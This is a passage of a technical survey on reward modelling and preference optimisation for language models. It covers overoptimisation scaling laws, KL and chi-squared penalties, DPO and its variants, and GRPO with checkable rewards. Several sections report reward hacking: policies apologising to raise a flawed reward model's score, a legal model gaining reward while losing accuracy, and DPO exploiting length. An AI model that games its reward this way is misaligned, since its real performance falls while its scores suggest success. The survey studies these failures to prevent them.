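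The starting model matters because it generates the candidate responses. If each response is good with probability γ, then ln(1/ε)/γ candidates are enough to include at least one good response with probability 1 − ε. A 99% chance takes about 46 candidates if γ is 10% and about 4,600 if γ is 0.1%. This analysis uses labels that mark individual responses as good or bad, not comparisons between responses, so the dependence on the starting model is not specific to comparisons.

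Shared features can also make up for missing comparisons, as in the earlier four-action example. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, and raters compare only the first two and prefer the second. A linear reward model then assigns the third a higher reward than the second, by the same margin as between the second and the first. Training can raise the third answer's probability to 67%, while the first falls to 9% and the second, which raters preferred, falls to 24%. This helps if the true reward is linear in those features, but does harm if the third answer is actually bad.

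### Overoptimisation

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score by apologising more, without answering any better. If true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, this is called overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing human raters with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised against each smaller model with PPO or with best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

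To measure how far a policy π had moved from the starting model π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses *y*. For best-of-N sampling it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward relative to the starting model followed these curves:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)
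- PPO: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

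Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward rises by half as much as the score, rather than falling. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves towards responses that the comparisons cover poorly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out that an imperfect reward model need not cause a fall, for instance if it overrates every response by the same amount.

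Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the size of the dataset affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy's gain over the starting model is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

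Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the policy's KL divergence, and *p* is the chance that a given response would also suit a new prompt. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of *m* normal draws is only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. Similarly, a policy with a KL divergence of *K* can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses.

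If *p* is 1, using 500 times as much data (raising *M* from 600 to 300,000) raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that having ten times as many comparisons justifies optimising further only until the KL divergence has increased by about 2.3.

In one set of experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest gold reward it reached grew almost exactly in line with √(ln M). A formula using ln M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better when the smallest model learned from noisy labels. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the growth is slow than that it follows √(ln M) specifically.

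The theory also treats every response outside the comparisons as average, which rules out generalisation between responses, but the experiments tested only new responses. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. They used no human labels and didn't train a policy.

A faulty reward can do damage very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, its accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than at the start, and its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007. If that is an average per token, the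 total for a 300-token answer would be about 2, so KL figures from different papers may not be comparable. The experiment is evidence about faulty rewards in general, not specifically about learning from comparisons.

### The KL penalty as a form of pessimism

The usual defence is to subtract β times the KL divergence from the policy's average score. In this section, a larger β means a stronger penalty. The best policy for this objective is

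π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where *r* is the fitted reward and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The penalty is a practical substitute for formal pessimism, which requires finding the worst case over plausible reward models. If the compared responses came from the starting model, responses that model rarely gives are also rare in the data, so the penalty discourages the policy from relying on them. But the penalty depends on how rare a response is under the starting model, not on how uncertain its reward is, so it discourages a rare response just as much when raters have compared it many times.

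In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The KL penalty's main theoretical weakness is that it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely each response becomes, which grows slowly. Suppose the starting model gives a certain response once in a million attempts, and the trained policy gives it 10% of the time. The response has become 100,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 1.06. Picking the best of seven responses has a similar KL divergence, but it never makes any response more than seven times as likely. A developer who allows enough divergence for best-of-seven sampling therefore also allows the policy to spend 10% of its attempts on a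 response that the data almost certainly lack.

### The chi-squared penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a penalty based on how much the reward model's errors can grow. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps between responses from the starting model π₀, and let *C* be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y from the trained policy π. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the average error on the trained policy's responses is at most ε√C.

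If the penalty is βC, the most that a policy can gain from these errors is

ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β)

This limit is the same for every policy. Apart from constants, *C* is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. *C* is about 3.8 for best-of-seven sampling and about 10,000 for the policy that favours the one-in-a-million response, so this penalty distinguishes two policies that the KL penalty does not.

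Huang and colleagues combine the chi-squared and KL penalties. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a response can become at most about 11 times as likely under the combined penalty, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

They illustrate the difference with four answers and a dataset of *n* comparisons. With *n* = 1,000, the starting model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 attempts each. The rest of the time it gives a fourth answer, also worth 0. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison, and the reward model may then mistake the rare answer worth 0 for the one worth 1. The table shows what happens if it does, with loss measured relative to always giving the decent answer.

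| β | KL penalty: chance of the overrated answer | KL penalty: loss | Combined penalty: chance of the overrated answer | Combined penalty: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.145 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.15 |

In this version, a β of 0.145 loses only 0.03, so Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they present it as a case in which no β gives the KL penalty a good trade-off. Their more elaborate construction does cover every β. Even in this version, the KL penalty's smallest loss is about ten times that of the combined penalty, and a β three times too small ruins the policy. The right β can't be determined from the comparisons, because none of them includes a rare answer.

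With the combined penalty and a suitable β, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover the comparator policy rather than every policy. The guarantee still contains a factor exponential in the reward range, and it assumes the Bradley–Terry model. The best β also depends on a coverage coefficient that the developer doesn't know. If preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, Huang and colleagues prove that covering the best policy isn't enough, however many comparisons there are.

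### What direct preference optimisation needs from the data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalised policy to express the reward through the policy:

r(y) = β · ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + constant

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

1 / ( 1 + exp( −β · [ ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] ) )

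The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training adjusts the policy to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It doesn't need to generate any new responses.

Cancelling the constant causes a problem because the DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B. Suppose the starting model gives A and B 1% each. A policy that gives them 2% and 0.5% has the same loss as one that gives them 0.2% and 0.05%. The second policy gives other responses 2.25 percentage points more probability than the first, and the loss for this comparison doesn't determine which responses get it.

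Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even if its implied rewards for the compared responses are nearly correct, including the additive constant. In their example, the starting model gives only two of three possible answers. If β is 0.1 and the implied reward of each of those two answers is too low by 0.05, the trained policy gives them only 61% of the time and gives the third answer the other 39%.

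Training a policy against a reward model can prevent this, because the policy generates responses during training and the KL penalty applies to them. As soon as the third answer appears, the penalty pushes its probability down. Song and colleagues bound the shortfall of both methods, in reward minus the KL penalty, by a constant times

coverage coefficient × √(mean squared reward error)

For DPO, the coefficient is the largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for any policy. For a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, it is the largest ratio for any policy within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, provided that the reward model's scores are capped.

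This separation is less extreme in practice than in the proof. DPO's objective falls to minus infinity in their example only because the starting model never gives the third answer, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The proof doesn't require the third answer to be bad. Real language models usually give every response some tiny probability, so the coefficient for DPO is enormous but finite. The coefficient for reinforcement learning can also be very large, as in the example of the one-in-a-million response. Song and colleagues suspect that a KL penalty is too weak for reinforcement learning to succeed with coverage of the comparator policy alone.

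They also tested a fix called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels. The table gives results for summarising online posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
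| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Both methods used the same comparisons, so generating responses during training helped even without new labels. Song and colleagues note that PPO's published win rates on this task are higher still, although PPO also trains a reward model and a value function.

DPO can overoptimise as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also describes how win rates change with KL divergence under DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length, which these methods often exploit, didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

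Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀), which adds the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
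| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The top row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference between the methods there is within the variation between runs. The chi-squared penalty mainly protects against a poor choice of settings. Part of that advantage arises because χPO's penalty is stronger than DPO's at the same β. But weakening the penalty tenfold lowered χPO's score by only a few points, while DPO's score collapsed.

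### Offline and on-policy comparisons

Song and colleagues summarise three earlier studies in which training on the current policy's own responses worked better than training on a fixed dataset, or helped when combined with it. In one of these studies, Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap and concluded that on-policy sampling was essential. Kim and colleagues, whose theory explains how each round of sampling improves coverage, report that on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily with each round.

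Experiments that compare on-policy and offline learning usually change the labels as well as the coverage. The on-policy learner receives new labels, often from an AI judge that can label any number of responses, while the offline learner has only its original dataset. The HyPO experiment avoids this problem because neither method gets new labels, but it tests on-policy regularisation rather than on-policy preference comparisons.

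New labels don't remove overoptimisation either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge's choices can overfit to that judge.

They also analyse reward distillation, a version of on-policy training that uses scalar labels. The policy learns from the numerical difference between two responses' scores instead of from a choice between them. If the scores have no noise, the policy converges faster than with DPO, because a choice is random even when the underlying rewards are fixed. This advantage requires a source of accurate scores.

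### Preference models and checkable rewards

Mathematics and programming problems offer such a source, because a program can check a final answer or run the code. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training mathematical reasoning, uses this kind of reward to avoid exploiting a reward model. It also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. When the reward is accurate for every response, there is less reason to keep the policy near the data.

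The closest matched test keeps everything but the reward the same. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports accuracy on 500 mathematics problems after 100 training steps with different rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary AI judge | 75.5% |
| AI judge trained to report its confidence accurately | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

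The better judge produced nearly as much improvement as the answer key. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points in the answer key's favour to 1.5 points in the judge's. The random reward is an important control because Qwen models, which many such studies use, improve on these problems even when the rewards are random or wrong (*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). Here the random reward produced no significant gain, so the judge's reward evidently carried information. But the experiment compares a learned judge with an answer key, so it does not test pairwise comparisons against scalar labels.

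*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests a reward model that represents preferences. The experiment keeps the prompts fixed and switches between this model and a program or model that checks answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the quality of open-ended answers.

| Prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checked answers | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 34.3 | 65.8 |
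| Questions from the web | Checked answers | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from the web | Preference model | 47.8 | 73.7 |

On the web questions, switching to the preference model changed no mathematics score by more than 1.5 points. The switch also made little difference to these scores on the mathematics prompts. The paper suggests that a strong preference model may already recognise correct reasoning. The preference model's advantage on open-ended answers is unsurprising, because checking a final answer gives no credit for clarity or helpfulness.

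*G3PO* (2026) also finds that neither training on checked answers nor training on a preference model is consistently better. Checked answers gave slightly better results on school-level mathematics problems, while the preference model was about equal, and sometimes marginally better, on competition problems. Combining both signals worked better than either alone on every benchmark. The two single-signal methods also used different learning algorithms, so the labels may not explain the differences in their results.

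None of these studies separates the effect of label type from the effects of the task and the algorithm. Even when the prompts and training procedure are the same, a preference model reflects its own training data, which may be far larger and more varied than the set of checked answers. It also scores different qualities. A cleaner test would label one set of responses with both types of label, fit the same network to each set of labels, and use each fitted network to train the same initial policy.

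Such a test would probably favour scalar labels on difficult problems. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, only 18% of random pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer. Comparing the answers in the other pairs gives no information about correctness, as in the earlier lock example, whereas checking each answer separately always shows whether it is correct.

### Training without a learned value function

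PPO usually trains a value function, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. The policy then learns from the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. Several of the experiments with checkable rewards instead use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic's prediction with the mean reward of a group of responses generated for the same prompt.

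Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem and 4 are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above the mean and each incorrect one 0.25 below it. GRPO also usually divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. The mean uses no bootstrapped estimates, so errors in a value function can't affect it. This method also gives every token in a response the same credit, including the mistaken steps in an answer that turns out to be right.

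A model learns nothing from comparing its answers with their group average if they all get the same reward. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it has an 85% chance of getting all 16 answers wrong. Adding a critic wouldn't supply a correct answer, so the starting model's coverage limits training with checkable rewards too.

Critics are also optional when the reward comes from a preference model. Song and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ahmadian and colleagues showing that REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, works well for language models in that setting. The matched tests of rewards don't measure how much a critic would add. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, uses GRPO with every reward, so the way the policy estimates value never changes.
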